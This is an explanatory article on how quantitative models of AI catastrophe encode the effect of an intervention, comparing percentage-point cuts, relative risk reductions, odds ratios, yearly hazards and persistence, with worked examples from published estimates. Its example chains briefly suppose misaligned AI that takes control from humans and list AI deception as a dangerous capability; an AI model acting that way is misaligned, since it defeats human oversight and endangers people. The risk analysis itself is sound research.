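# How quantitative models of AI catastrophe represent the effect of an intervention

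## What an effectiveness parameter does in a catastrophe model

A quantitative model of AI catastrophe calculates the probability that artificial intelligence causes a defined disaster within a defined period. The disaster might be human extinction, a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, or a death toll above some threshold. Researchers and funders use such models to judge how large the danger is and how a particular intervention, such as a law, safeguard or research program, would change it. To include an intervention in the model, the modeler has to express its effect as a number, called the effectiveness parameter.

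The approach comes from engineering, where it is called probabilistic risk assessment. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, trace its rise to the Apollo space program. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a landmark early example, the Reactor Safety Study. Its analysts broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined these into an estimate for the whole accident. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on that study and want a similar output for AI, namely the probability that harm passes a set threshold by a set date.

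Analysts have much less evidence to work with for AI than for reactors. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to count failures, so Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to give broad bands, such as the order of magnitude of a likelihood, and to write down the assumptions behind them.

### Risk with and without the intervention

*Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, a paper on causal reasoning in public health, defines an effect as a numerical contrast, such as a difference or a ratio, between the outcomes that would follow two different actions. In its example, smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking, but can prevent it compared with smoking two packs, so "the effect of smoking a pack a day" has no definite meaning without a stated alternative.

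A modeler runs the catastrophe model once without the intervention, to get the baseline risk, p₀, and once with it, to get a second probability, p₁. An effectiveness parameter is a rule for getting from p₀ to p₁.

At most one of the two runs describes what will really happen. If a government passes a law, nobody will see the world in which it did not, which is called the counterfactual. *DAG-informed regression modelling, agent-based modelling and microsimulation modelling* gives the example of a driver who turns left at a fork, arrives late for work and blames the turn. She may be right, but she cannot know when she would have arrived by the other road. Medical researchers get around this problem by comparing similar groups of patients. There is only one world to observe for a global catastrophe, so both probabilities rest heavily on judgment.

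Two recent works give examples of such a pair of numbers. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period of development between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, the probability of an irreversible loss of human control during that period is 75%, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The probability is 8% under a policy that first puts all of a laboratory's computing power into safety research and then resumes development.

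In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate the probability of catastrophic harm from each of 24 kinds of AI risk between late 2025 and late 2030. They collected one set of estimates for business as usual and another for "pragmatic mitigations". For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as weapons design or deception, the average probability was 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with the mitigations.

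### A chain of three steps

A modeler can guess p₀ in one go or assemble it from parts. The usual parts are conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has occurred, and P(B | A) stands for the probability of B given A. A chain model multiplies the conditional probabilities of successive steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

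Multiplying in this way requires each factor to be conditional on the steps before it. For example, an expert who estimates the probability of misalignment while picturing today's chatbots has supplied the wrong factor for a chain about far more capable systems. The steps do not have to be independent (two events are independent if learning that one occurred does not change the probability of the other). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about its own decomposition of existential risk, which follows from the multiplication rule alone.

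The simplest useful chain has three steps and ends in human extinction, or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity, within the next 25 years. Its numbers are illustrative, chosen to be easy to multiply.

1. Someone builds AI capable of taking control from humans within the period: 0.5.
2. Given that, the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend: 0.4.
3. Given a capable and misaligned AI, the catastrophe follows before the period ends: 0.5.

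The product is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, a baseline risk of 10%. This is the whole risk only if no other route leads to the same outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows a modeler to leave out the second of its two branches only by explicitly setting that branch's probability to zero. The three-step chain sets the probability of every other route to zero. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add a second route for AI that starts out aligned and goes wrong later.

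Dependencies often branch, and a network represents branching better than a chain does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) explains that each node in a Bayesian network represents a conditional probability distribution and each arrow represents a dependency. An influence diagram adds decision nodes, whose values someone chooses, to a Bayesian network. Barrett and Baum (2016) drew an influence diagram in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* with interventions such as review boards for risky research as decision nodes, but they did not assign probabilities to it.

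*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines an intervention on such a network as replacing the conditional distributions at one or more nodes and leaving the rest unchanged. The joint probability is still a product, but some of its factors are different. In the three-step chain, a research program that makes misalignment less likely lowers the 0.4 and leaves the two factors of 0.5 unchanged.

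### One effect in four encodings

Suppose an intervention lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%. An encoding is the mathematical form a model uses to represent that effect, and four encodings are common.

| Encoding | What the modeler writes down | Risk with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point cut | 2 points | 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 |
| Relative risk reduction | 20% | 0.10 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.08 |
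| Probability of success times counterfactual impact | a 25% chance of an 8-point cut | 0.10 − 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.08 |
| Shift in a conditional probability | misalignment falls from 0.4 to 0.32 | 0.5 × 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.08 |

The first two are standard in medicine. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviewers of medical trials, defines the risk difference as one group's risk minus the other's. The percentage-point cut, p₀ − p₁, is this difference with the sign chosen so that a benefit is positive. Dividing the cut by p₀ gives the relative risk reduction. Modelers often express very small risks in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. The cut in the example is 200 basis points.

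Medical statisticians also use the odds ratio, which compares odds, p/(1 − p), instead of probabilities. A 10% risk is odds of 0.111 and an 8% risk is odds of 0.087, so the program's odds ratio is 0.78. This is close to the risk ratio of 0.80 because the event is fairly rare. The gap widens for common events, and Higgins and colleagues warn that readers who mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio then overestimate the treatment's effect.

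In the third encoding, the research has a 25% chance of success. The risk falls to 2% if it succeeds and stays at 10% if it fails, so the 8% is an average over the two cases (0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 10%). The 8-point cut is the program's counterfactual impact when it succeeds, which is the difference between the risk with the program and the risk without it. A discovery that another group would have made the following year adds little to that difference, however good the science.

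In the fourth encoding, the modeler assumes that the program affects only the misalignment factor in the chain. Under this assumption, the program does not, for example, raise the first factor by making AI more attractive to deploy.

All four rows end at 8%, so the choice among them does not affect a decision about this program at this baseline. The choice matters when someone reuses the parameter in a new situation. A critic may put the baseline at 3% instead of 10%. A funder may ask what twice the budget would buy, or whether the program is still worth its cost once a government has adopted licensing. The drop from 10% to 8% is not enough to answer these questions. The answers depend on assumptions built into each encoding, often without anyone having chosen them, and they differ from one encoding to another. Comparing the encodings therefore requires working out what each assumes about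 the baseline, the budget and the other interventions, and when the differences are large enough to change what someone should fund or enact.

Absolute and relative measures of effectiveness diverge in the study by Saeri and colleagues. Under pragmatic mitigations, the risk from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and the risk from competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states, fell from 16.6% to 7%. Both fell by about 10 points, but the relative reduction was about 44% for the first and 58% for the second. Saeri and colleagues note that the higher risks may have fallen by more points partly because a high number has more room to drop, and that their design cannot separate this from a belief that those risks are easier to treat.

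### What an effectiveness number must specify

No one can check or use the claim "This program cuts AI risk by 2 points" unless it specifies the outcome, the period, the baseline, the scale of effort and what else people are doing about the problem.

The definition of catastrophe limits how many percentage points an intervention can take off the risk. Saeri and colleagues counted as catastrophic, among other things, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They point out that earlier forecasting tournaments used stricter definitions, 800 million deaths in one case, and produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030, which are too low for any program to reduce the risk by 2 percentage points.

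Unclear time periods cause similar confusion. *Stop talking about p(doom)* objects that "p(doom)", the popular shorthand for the probability of AI disaster, can refer to death within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, or soon after human-level AI arrives, among other things. In the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents got one of three wordings of the extinction question, and only one wording set a time limit, "within the next 100 years".

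Some models divide a long period into short intervals and use a hazard, the probability of catastrophe in one interval given survival up to then. The probability of catastrophe over the whole period is less than the sum of the hazards. In Gan's illustration, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a probability of about 11%, not 12%. Over 25 years, the 10% baseline corresponds to a constant hazard of about 0.42% a year, and the program's 8% corresponds to about 0.33%.

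The choice of time period can mislead most when an intervention delays a danger. If a pause in development moves a danger from year 24 to year 27, the pause removes that danger entirely in a 25-year model. In a 50-year model, it doesn't reduce the danger unless people use the extra three years to make AI safer.

The baseline has to come with a size, because the same relative effect can be large or trivial. Higgins and colleagues give the case of a treatment that removes a quarter of the risk: it may take a risk from 80% to 60%, or from 4% to 3%. For AI the range of possible baselines is enormous. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similar disempowerment, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. (The 10% in the title is the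 median answer of 241 language models, which Kauk thinks likely echo published polls.)

The baseline also needs a policy assumption, and the question those researchers answered didn't specify one. A researcher who said 5% may have already assumed a great deal of successful safety work. If so, a modeler who subtracts the effect of safety work from that 5% counts it twice.

An intervention's effect depends on how much money or effort goes into it. Gan's model specifies this amount in its main scenario, where a laboratory that puts all its computing power into safety research halves the hazard every 2.9 months. Gan fitted this figure to forecasters' judgments and says that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. Saeri and colleagues specified no amount and described their mitigations only as "pragmatic and cost-effective", because they feared that a figure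 such as a share of GDP would anchor the experts on a number whose practical meaning was unclear. They acknowledge that different experts may therefore have imagined different packages of policies.

An intervention's effect can also depend on which other interventions are in place. In the business-as-usual scenario of Saeri and colleagues, organizations and governments continue their existing practices and add no AI-specific measures. This is a clear reference point, but a funder who expects new laws next year needs a different one, because a program's effect on top of those laws may be smaller or larger than its effect without them. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, and that modelers can rarely justify doing so.

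For the three-step example, a complete statement would be: "If no one else takes further measures, adding a research program that costs $100 million in total to what laboratories and governments already do lowers the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI within 25 years from 10% to 8%."

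## Percentage-point cuts in risk

A modeler who encodes an effect as a percentage-point cut subtracts a fixed amount, d, from the baseline:

p₁ = p₀ − d

In the three-step example, d is 0.02. Everyday wording often leaves it unclear whether a reduction is in percentage points or relative to the starting risk. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that "a 20% reduction in risk" can mean a fall from 30% to 10% or from 10% to 8%.

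### Why the baseline drops out

Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of an intervention with the monetary value of the harm it prevents. If a catastrophe would cause a loss worth L, an intervention that cuts its probability from p₀ to p₀ − d reduces the expected loss by dL, whatever the value of p₀. Two officials who put the baseline at 3% and 30% can therefore agree on what a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth, provided they agree that the intervention achieves it.

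Governments already price L using the value of a statistical life, which is what citizens will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. In the United States it is around $10 million. Two calculations use this figure to value a cut in risk without a baseline. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill used it to argue that a 0.1-point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country is worth over $1 trillion to Americans. Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses it to find that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head.

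This works as long as L counts only people alive today. If L includes future generations, the value of a cut depends on the baseline risk, because the number of people who will ever live depends on the risks that remain. Thorstad models a population of 10 billion that could last a million years, with a constant risk r of extinction in each century. Lowering that risk to r − d in every century adds about 10¹² × d / (r(r − d)) years of human life. For a cut of one basis point, the formula gives 2.5 billion life-years if r is 20% and about a trillion if r is 1%. The same cut adds about 400 times as many life-years at the lower risk because humanity is more likely to survive the centuries that follow.

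### Two published cuts and the grounds for them

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether the US government should fund a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They project that the package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and their itemized costs add up to $319.6 billion. Most of this is for biosecurity, including about $122 billion for a network that monitors water for new pathogens. Up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance.

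Shulman and Thornley expect the package to lower the probability of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They say they lack the space for a full defense and offer a thought experiment instead. It involves an enormous set of worlds like ours that differ only in the things we are uncertain about. They claim that the measures would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds, and they call this "a low bar". One in 1,000 is 0.1%, so the thought experiment restates their estimate. It may help readers consult their intuitions, but it adds no evidence about how well the measures work.

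The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so a catastrophe of this size gives each American at least a 5/9 chance of dying. A 0.1-point cut in the risk therefore saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion when discounted at 7% a year for ten years. Even the discounted figure is well above the cost. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is "a better estimate" of the cut. With that figure and less cautious values for a life and for the discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

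On Shulman and Thornley's most cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points, so a reader can think the 0.1-point estimate is considerably too high and still accept the conclusion. Judging that estimate requires some view of the baseline risk. Shulman and Thornley derive a risk of about 1.85% for the decade from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, which makes the 0.1-point cut about 5% of the risk and the 0.5-point cut about 27%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would have to believe that the package eliminates it to accept the 0.1-point cut. Shulman and Thornley make a similar comparison in a footnote on pandemics as damaging as COVID-19. They take the annual risk to be 1%, so a 0.2-point cut would be a fifth of it, and they conclude that such a cut "seems easily achievable".

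Their 0.1-point cut is for the whole package, so it does not isolate the effect of the AI spending. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, give a figure for AI alone. They report that expert judgment tends to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at 1–10%, and they use 0.1% over the coming century as a highly conservative value. They then estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two gives a cut of at least 0.001 percentage points. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide such estimates.

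Greaves and MacAskill present their 0.001% cut in risk as an absolute reduction, but they derived it from a relative reduction of 1%. With a baseline risk of 5%, the median in two surveys they cite, the same relative reduction would cut risk by 0.05 percentage points, fifty times as much. Anyone who copies the 0.001% into a model with a 5% baseline is using a number that Greaves and MacAskill chose for a far lower risk. Their own argument still works with the low figure because the stakes they assume are so large. On their main estimate of 10²⁴ future beings, every $100 spent does as much good as saving a trillion lives.

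### Basis points per billion dollars

Dividing the cut in risk by its cost gives a rate, usually expressed as basis points of risk removed per billion dollars. Funders like this unit because it lets them compare interventions as different as a research grant and a treaty campaign.

Many of the figures in circulation go back to a forum question, *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01%* (Linch, 2021), about how much the effective altruism movement should pay to cut existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. Linch was comfortable with $100 million and leaned weakly against $1 billion. Linch got these figures by working backwards, with some adjustments, from one unnamed project that people had recently come to think worth funding. Linch later called them "relatively off-the-cuff" and worried that other people would build on them.

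The other answers had similar grounds. One respondent offered a "very rough gut estimate" of $1 billion. Another started at $50 million, then lowered it to $25 million after deciding they would not take $100 million away from existing work in exchange for one basis point.

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), an older work published this year, collects several such figures and adds a model of technical AI safety research. In the model, the whole field removes between 0.01% and 2% of existential risk and employs 300 to 10,000 people for three to seven years. Dividing the cost of employing them by the reduction in risk gives $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point.

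| Source | What the money buys | Cost of one basis point | Basis points per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley | Government package against three dangers | At most $40 billion | At least 0.025 |
| Greaves and MacAskill | Targeted AI spending | At most $10 billion | At least 0.1 |
| Linch and respondents | Additional grants | $25 million to $1 billion | 1 to 40 |
| NunoSempere | Technical AI safety research | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | 0.8 to 556 |

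The highest rate is about 22,000 times the lowest, partly because the first two rows are cautious lower bounds and partly because the estimates cover different outcomes and periods. But even for one kind of work in one model, the top of NunoSempere's range is nearly 700 times the bottom. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group that uses this unit for hypothetical projects "assuming no diminishing marginal returns", says that 50 to 150 basis points per billion is outside the range that existential risk researchers give.

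Because the spread is so wide, the choice of average matters. NunoSempere's median cost is about $27 million per basis point, but the mean is $94 billion, presumably because the cut is close to zero in a few simulated cases, which makes their cost per point enormous. Averaging basis points per dollar instead gives about one basis point per $7 million. A funder with a fixed budget who values a program at d times the stakes should use this last average, because it gives the expected cut.

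Collections of these figures also tend to mix what it costs to reduce risk by a basis point with what that reduction is worth. One answer in Linch's thread was $3.5 billion, which is 7 billion people times 0.01% times $5,000, the rough cost of saving a life through the best global health charities. That is the most it would be worth paying, not an estimate of the actual cost. NunoSempere illustrates the difference with headphones, which may be worth $6,000 to their owner and still sell for under $500.

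### Annual or total spending

A cut in percentage points is easy to confuse with a cut as a share of the total risk. Effective Institutions Project's *A landscape analysis of institutional improvement* estimates how far philanthropists could reduce existential risk by improving decisions at bodies such as OpenAI and the US Congress. It puts the baseline risk at about 8% over a century and estimates that reform at 41 institutions could remove up to 1.2 percentage points. Its summary instead gives a share, stating that "$100 million a year" could eliminate as much as a tenth of the total risk.

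A reader tried in the comments to turn this into a rate. At $100 million a year, ten years of spending comes to $1 billion for a cut of roughly one percentage point, or 100 basis points per billion dollars. But the spreadsheet seemed to describe an effort lasting a century, which would cost $10 billion. If that sum covers only one institution, the top ten would cost $100 billion, and the rate would be 1 basis point per billion.

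The project replied that the model assumed a single commitment of $100 million to each institution, perhaps spread over several years. The annual figure in the summary was for funders who work on multiple institutions. Ten commitments make $1 billion, so the intended rate was 100, though the project also asked readers to treat the absolute numbers with great suspicion. The reader still thought that rate quite optimistic.

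By Linch's thresholds, this misunderstanding would determine whether the grant is funded. At 100 basis points per billion dollars, each basis point costs $10 million, and Linch would happily pay ten times that. If the rate is only 1 basis point per billion dollars, the cost rises to $1 billion per basis point, which Linch leaned against funding.

The size of the cut can be misstated in the same way as the spending. If the risk is low, removing one basis point in every year of a century lowers the century's total risk by nearly 100 times as much as removing one basis point from that total. Conversion errors also occur. NunoSempere's list includes a program that removes 0.6% of risk, or 60 basis points, for $8 billion to $20 billion. It gives the cost as $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, but the correct range is $133 million to $333 million.

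### Six programs and a 10% risk

Anyone who reuses a percentage-point cut in a new situation assumes that the cut stays the same size. The program that lowers a 10% risk to 8% prevents a fifth of catastrophes. If a critic puts the baseline at 3%, subtracting the same two points leaves 1%, and the program now prevents two thirds of them. If the critic puts it at 1%, the new risk is −1%. The formula allows this, so a modeler has to cap the cut at the baseline risk. Linch applies such a cap to asteroids. If their total risk this century is one in a million, no asteroid program can remove more than a hundredth of a basis point.

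A fixed price per basis point has the same defect. At $1 billion per 100 basis points, $10 billion would eliminate a 10% risk, and an eleventh billion would reduce it to −1%.

The encoding also assumes that the effects of different programs can be added together. Suppose six research programs each cut the risk by 2 percentage points when tested alone against the 10% baseline. Adding their effects gives a 12-point cut and a risk of −2%. Setting a floor at zero prevents the negative risk but doesn't correct the mistake, because it implies that five programs make catastrophe impossible, that the fifth does as much good as the first, and that the sixth does nothing.

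A defender of percentage points can reply that the cut is meant only as a local approximation. Any smooth relationship between effort and risk is nearly linear over a small enough range, and d is the slope of that line times the size of the program. Greaves and MacAskill use the cut this way when they scale the effect of $1 billion of spending down to a single donor's $10,000. They also say they are unsure whether their argument would hold if the world already spent 10% of its GDP on the long-term future.

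The reply is sound for small programs. Suppose each of the six programs stops a fifth of the catastrophes the others would leave. Together they reduce the risk from 10% to 10% × 0.8⁶, or 2.6%, a cut of 7.4 points. Adding the separate cuts gives 12 points, which is 63% too high. If each program stops only 1% of the remaining catastrophes, adding gives 0.6 points and the true cut is 0.585, so the error is under 3%. The total must also be small, because a hundred of those 0.1-point programs would again add up to the entire 10%.

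A linear estimate also works only for small budgets. One respondent in Linch's thread assumed the movement had $50 billion and guessed that losing $2 billion would raise existential risk over the next century from 10% to 10.13%. They treated the relationship as roughly linear up to that point. If it stayed linear, losing all $50 billion would raise the risk by about 3.3 points, but the respondent guessed 7 points.

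Subtracting a fixed number of percentage points introduces little error for a single grant if the baseline risk is close to the one used to estimate the cut and the other programs in the field stay much the same. A national strategy or a funder's whole portfolio can easily be too large for this method, and the modeler then needs a rule for how the cut shrinks as the risk falls.

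## Relative risk reduction

The simplest such rule makes the cut proportional to the baseline. The modeler chooses a share f, the relative risk reduction, and writes:

p₁ = p₀ × (1 − f)

In the three-step example, f is 20%. A critic who puts the baseline at 3% gets a new risk of 2.4%, and one who puts it at 1% gets 0.8%. As long as f is no more than 100%, the risk cannot fall below zero, so the modeler needs no cap.

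The rule assumes that the program removes the same share of the risk however high the risk is. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, follows Toby Ord in finding this plausible, because eliminating a percentage point of risk should be much harder when few remain. Doctors make the same assumption when they combine a patient's baseline risk with the relative risk found in trials, as two standard guides, the Cochrane handbook and the GRADE guidelines, recommend (Huitfeldt 2022, *Mindel C. Sheps*).

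Doctors can test the assumption by comparing trials in high-risk and low-risk patients. Modelers of AI catastrophe have no such trials, but they can ask why people disagree about the baseline. Suppose the critic gets 3% by lowering the probability of the first step, AI capable of taking control, from 0.5 to 0.15. Research that lowers the probability of misalignment from 0.4 to 0.32 still removes a fifth of the risk. But suppose the critic instead gets 3% by lowering the probability of misalignment to 0.12, because developers will fix most problems without help. Then the program may have little left to fix, and the original estimate doesn't support a further cut of a fifth.

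### Risk or survival

Cutting the probability of catastrophe by a given percentage has a different effect from raising the probability of survival (no catastrophe) by the same percentage. If the baseline risk is 90%, a 20% relative cut lowers it to 72%, so the probability of survival rises from 10% to 28%. A 20% relative rise in the probability of survival takes it from 10% to only 12%, which leaves a risk of 88%.

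Modelling an intervention as a proportional cut in risk suits a catastrophe that happens only if several things go wrong, as in the three-step chain, because lowering the probability of any one step by a fifth lowers the total risk by a fifth, whatever the probabilities of the other steps.

When survival requires many things to go right, a proportional rise in survival represents an intervention better than a proportional cut in risk. Suppose humanity survives only if developers align their AI (0.5), nobody then uses it for a devastating attack (0.4), and states avoid a war over it (0.5). The probability of survival is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. A program that raises the first factor from 0.5 to 0.6 raises survival by the same proportion, to 12%. Solving alignment completely would raise survival only to 20%, so alignment research could not cut risk by 20%, which would mean 28% survival.

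Huitfeldt describes two formal defects of the relative risk. Its predictions depend on which outcome the analyst counts, a problem medical statisticians have known about since 1958, when the biostatistician Mindel Sheps published "Shall We Count the Living or the Dead?" It can also produce probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, raising an 80% risk by half would give 120%. Relative changes in survival have the same defect, since a 20% increase would take 90% survival to 108%.

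Sheps's solution was to compare death rates when a treatment helps and survival rates when it harms. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) justifies this with a causal model in which hidden "switches" determine whether a treatment works in a given patient. If a treatment prevents death in a fixed share of patients, regardless of their other risks, it reduces deaths by the same proportion in high-risk and low-risk groups. According to the paper, this model will rarely describe reality perfectly.

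A constant relative risk reduction would describe the effect of an emergency shutdown system that stopped a fifth of AI catastrophes, whatever their cause. It does not describe the effect of alignment research in the example where survival has three requirements, because alignment research does nothing about attacks or war. Sheps's advice for harmful treatments is useful for safety work that might backfire, for example by making a dangerous system look ready to deploy. If such work causes a catastrophe in a tenth of the cases that would otherwise have gone well, it raises a 10% risk to 19% and a 90% risk to 91%.

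### The odds ratio

A modeler who doesn't want to choose between risk and survival can multiply the odds of catastrophe by a fixed odds ratio, ω:

p₁/(1 − p₁) = ω × p₀/(1 − p₀)

The odds of survival are one divided by the odds of catastrophe. Dividing the odds of catastrophe by some number therefore multiplies the odds of survival by the same number, so the modeler gets the same result whichever outcome they count. The resulting probability always stays between 0 and 1.

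The program that lowers a 10% risk to 8% has an odds ratio of 0.78. The same ratio lowers a 90% risk to 87.6%. At very high risks, it raises the probability of survival by up to 28% in relative terms. The drop in percentage points is largest near the middle of the range, where a 50% risk falls to 43.9%.

This symmetry is convenient, but it gives no reason to expect a program's odds ratio to be the same at every baseline. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* argues that the conditions under which Sheps's preferred measure stays stable are better understood than those for any other measure of effect.

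### Yearly hazard and total risk

Many models apply the proportional cut to the hazard in each year or month instead of to the total risk. Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model, for instance, applies it to yearly risk. The two methods give nearly the same result when the total risk is low, but very different results when it is high.

With a constant yearly hazard h, the probability of surviving T years is S = (1 − h)^T. When h is small, 1 − h is close to e^(−h), so S is approximately e^(−hT). Cutting the hazard by a share f replaces h with (1 − f)h, and the new probability of survival is:

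e^(−(1 − f)hT) = (e^(−hT))^(1 − f) ≈ S^(1 − f)

A 10% cut in hazard reduces total risk by less than a direct 10% cut in total risk would, and the difference grows with the total risk. If the total risk was 10%, the survival probability rises from 0.9 to 0.9^0.9, or 0.9095, and the risk falls to 9.05%, close to the 9% that a direct cut would give. If the total risk was 90%, the survival probability rises from 0.1 to 0.1^0.9, or 0.126, and the risk falls only to 87.4%. A direct cut would give 81%, and matching that would take a 28% cut in hazard.

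The effect shrinks because avoiding a catastrophe in one year leaves humanity exposed in later years. Humanity will probably get through those years when the total risk is 10%, but when it is 90%, most of the catastrophes the program prevents early on are followed by another before the period ends.

A claim that a program "improves the odds by 20%" could therefore mean at least four things. With a baseline of 90%, they give these results:

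| What changes by 20% | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| Total risk falls | 72% |
| Yearly hazard falls | 84.2% |
| Odds of catastrophe fall | 87.8% |
| Probability of survival rises | 88% |

If the baseline risk is 10%, cutting the risk, the hazard or the odds by 20% leaves a risk of between 8% and 8.2%, so someone who thinks AI catastrophe is unlikely can mostly ignore the difference between the three.

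### How long the effect lasts

A model must also specify how long a cut in hazard lasts. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* calls this the action's persistence. A law that restricts computing power for AI might last five years, until a new government repeals it, while a shield in space against asteroids might work for thousands of years. In the model, an action multiplies the hazard by 1 − f for a chosen number of years, and then the hazard returns to its old path. For example, if the hazards in four successive periods are 50%, 50%, 20% and 40%, an action that halves the hazard for the first three changes them to 25%, 25%, 10% and 40%.

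If the hazard is constant and the effect lasts for a share q of the period, survival becomes approximately S^(1 − fq). In the three-step example, a 20% cut in hazard that lasts all 25 years lowers the risk from 10% to 8.1%. If the cut lasts only the first five years, the risk is 9.6%. The result depends heavily on when the danger comes. If the whole 10% risk falls within those first five years, the temporary cut lowers the risk as much as a permanent one would.

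Muñoz Morán works through a case with a yearly hazard of 0.2229%, which adds up to a 20% risk over a century. An action that halves the hazard for five years lowers the century's risk only to about 19.6%, a relative reduction of 2.2%. The action is still worth 28.6 years of a world like today's, because Muñoz Morán assumes that the hazard drops to 0.01% a year after the first century and that humanity can last up to 10,000 years.

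Making a risk reduction last longer has diminishing returns. When risk and the value of each year are constant, Muñoz Morán finds that extending a small reduction from one year to 50 multiplies its value by about 47. Extending it from 500 years to 2,000 multiplies its value by only about 1.5, because humanity is less likely to survive to the later years.

Muñoz Morán suspects that persistence rarely exceeds 50 years, partly because political and technological change would weaken an action's effects and partly because someone else would eventually do something similar. The second reason makes persistence hard to measure. Suppose an action protects the world in years 1 to 10, but someone else would have taken the same action in year 5, protecting it through year 14. The first actor adds protection in years 1 to 4. But if the second person then sees no need to act, the world loses protection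 in years 11 to 14. Muñoz Morán leaves open how to count such cases.

### Ord's model of the future

These models of persistence grew out of an argument about how much the whole future is worth. Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, presents a simple model in which reducing existential risk is "large, but not overwhelming" in value. The model gives each century of human existence the same value v and the same risk of extinction r, and it assigns no value to anything after extinction. The expected value of the future is:

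v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk per century is 20%, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

Suppose an action cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. It raises the probability of surviving this century by fr. Surviving is worth v/r, which includes the value of this century and the expected value of all later ones. The action is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r. Halving this century's risk adds half a century of expected value whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

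The higher the risk, the more percentage points there are to remove, but the less future there is to protect. Sittler quotes Ord's conclusion that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes" of high and low risk. The benefit must also be weighed against the difficulty of achieving it, and Ord thinks halving the risk could require giving up new technologies or accepting much stronger surveillance.

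Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* extends this model to challenge the view that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is therefore astronomically important. Switching from relative to absolute cuts weakens the case for this view further, because a cut of d percentage points this century is worth dv/r, which shrinks as the risk rises. Assuming that value grows steadily with each century doesn't save the case either, because a 10% relative cut is then worth half of the present century's value at a 20% risk, but 50 times that century's value at a 0.2% risk.

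Muñoz Morán drops Ord's assumptions of constant risk and constant value but keeps the proportional cut because it makes risk reduction progressively harder, which seems realistic. The results depend far more on what the future looks like than on the program. A 0.01% cut that lasts between one and 50 years is worth anywhere from one ten-thousandth of a year's value to about half a million years' value.

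### This century or every century

A program can cut the risk by a share f in this century alone or in every century, and the two are easy to confuse because f is the same. *High risk, low reward* shows that in Ord's model, a cut in every century is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the risk per century. With a 20% risk, a 10% cut in every century is worth five ninths of a century, compared with a tenth of a century for a cut in this century alone. With a 1% risk, the permanent cut is worth about 11 centuries, over a hundred times as much as the temporary one.

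Thorstad finds this confusion in a 2017 biosecurity model by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in which $250 billion buys a 1% relative reduction in the risk of biological catastrophe. Under one of their three estimates of that risk, 0.005% to 0.014% a century, the program costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. They assume a population of 10 billion for a million years and apply the 1% reduction to that whole period.

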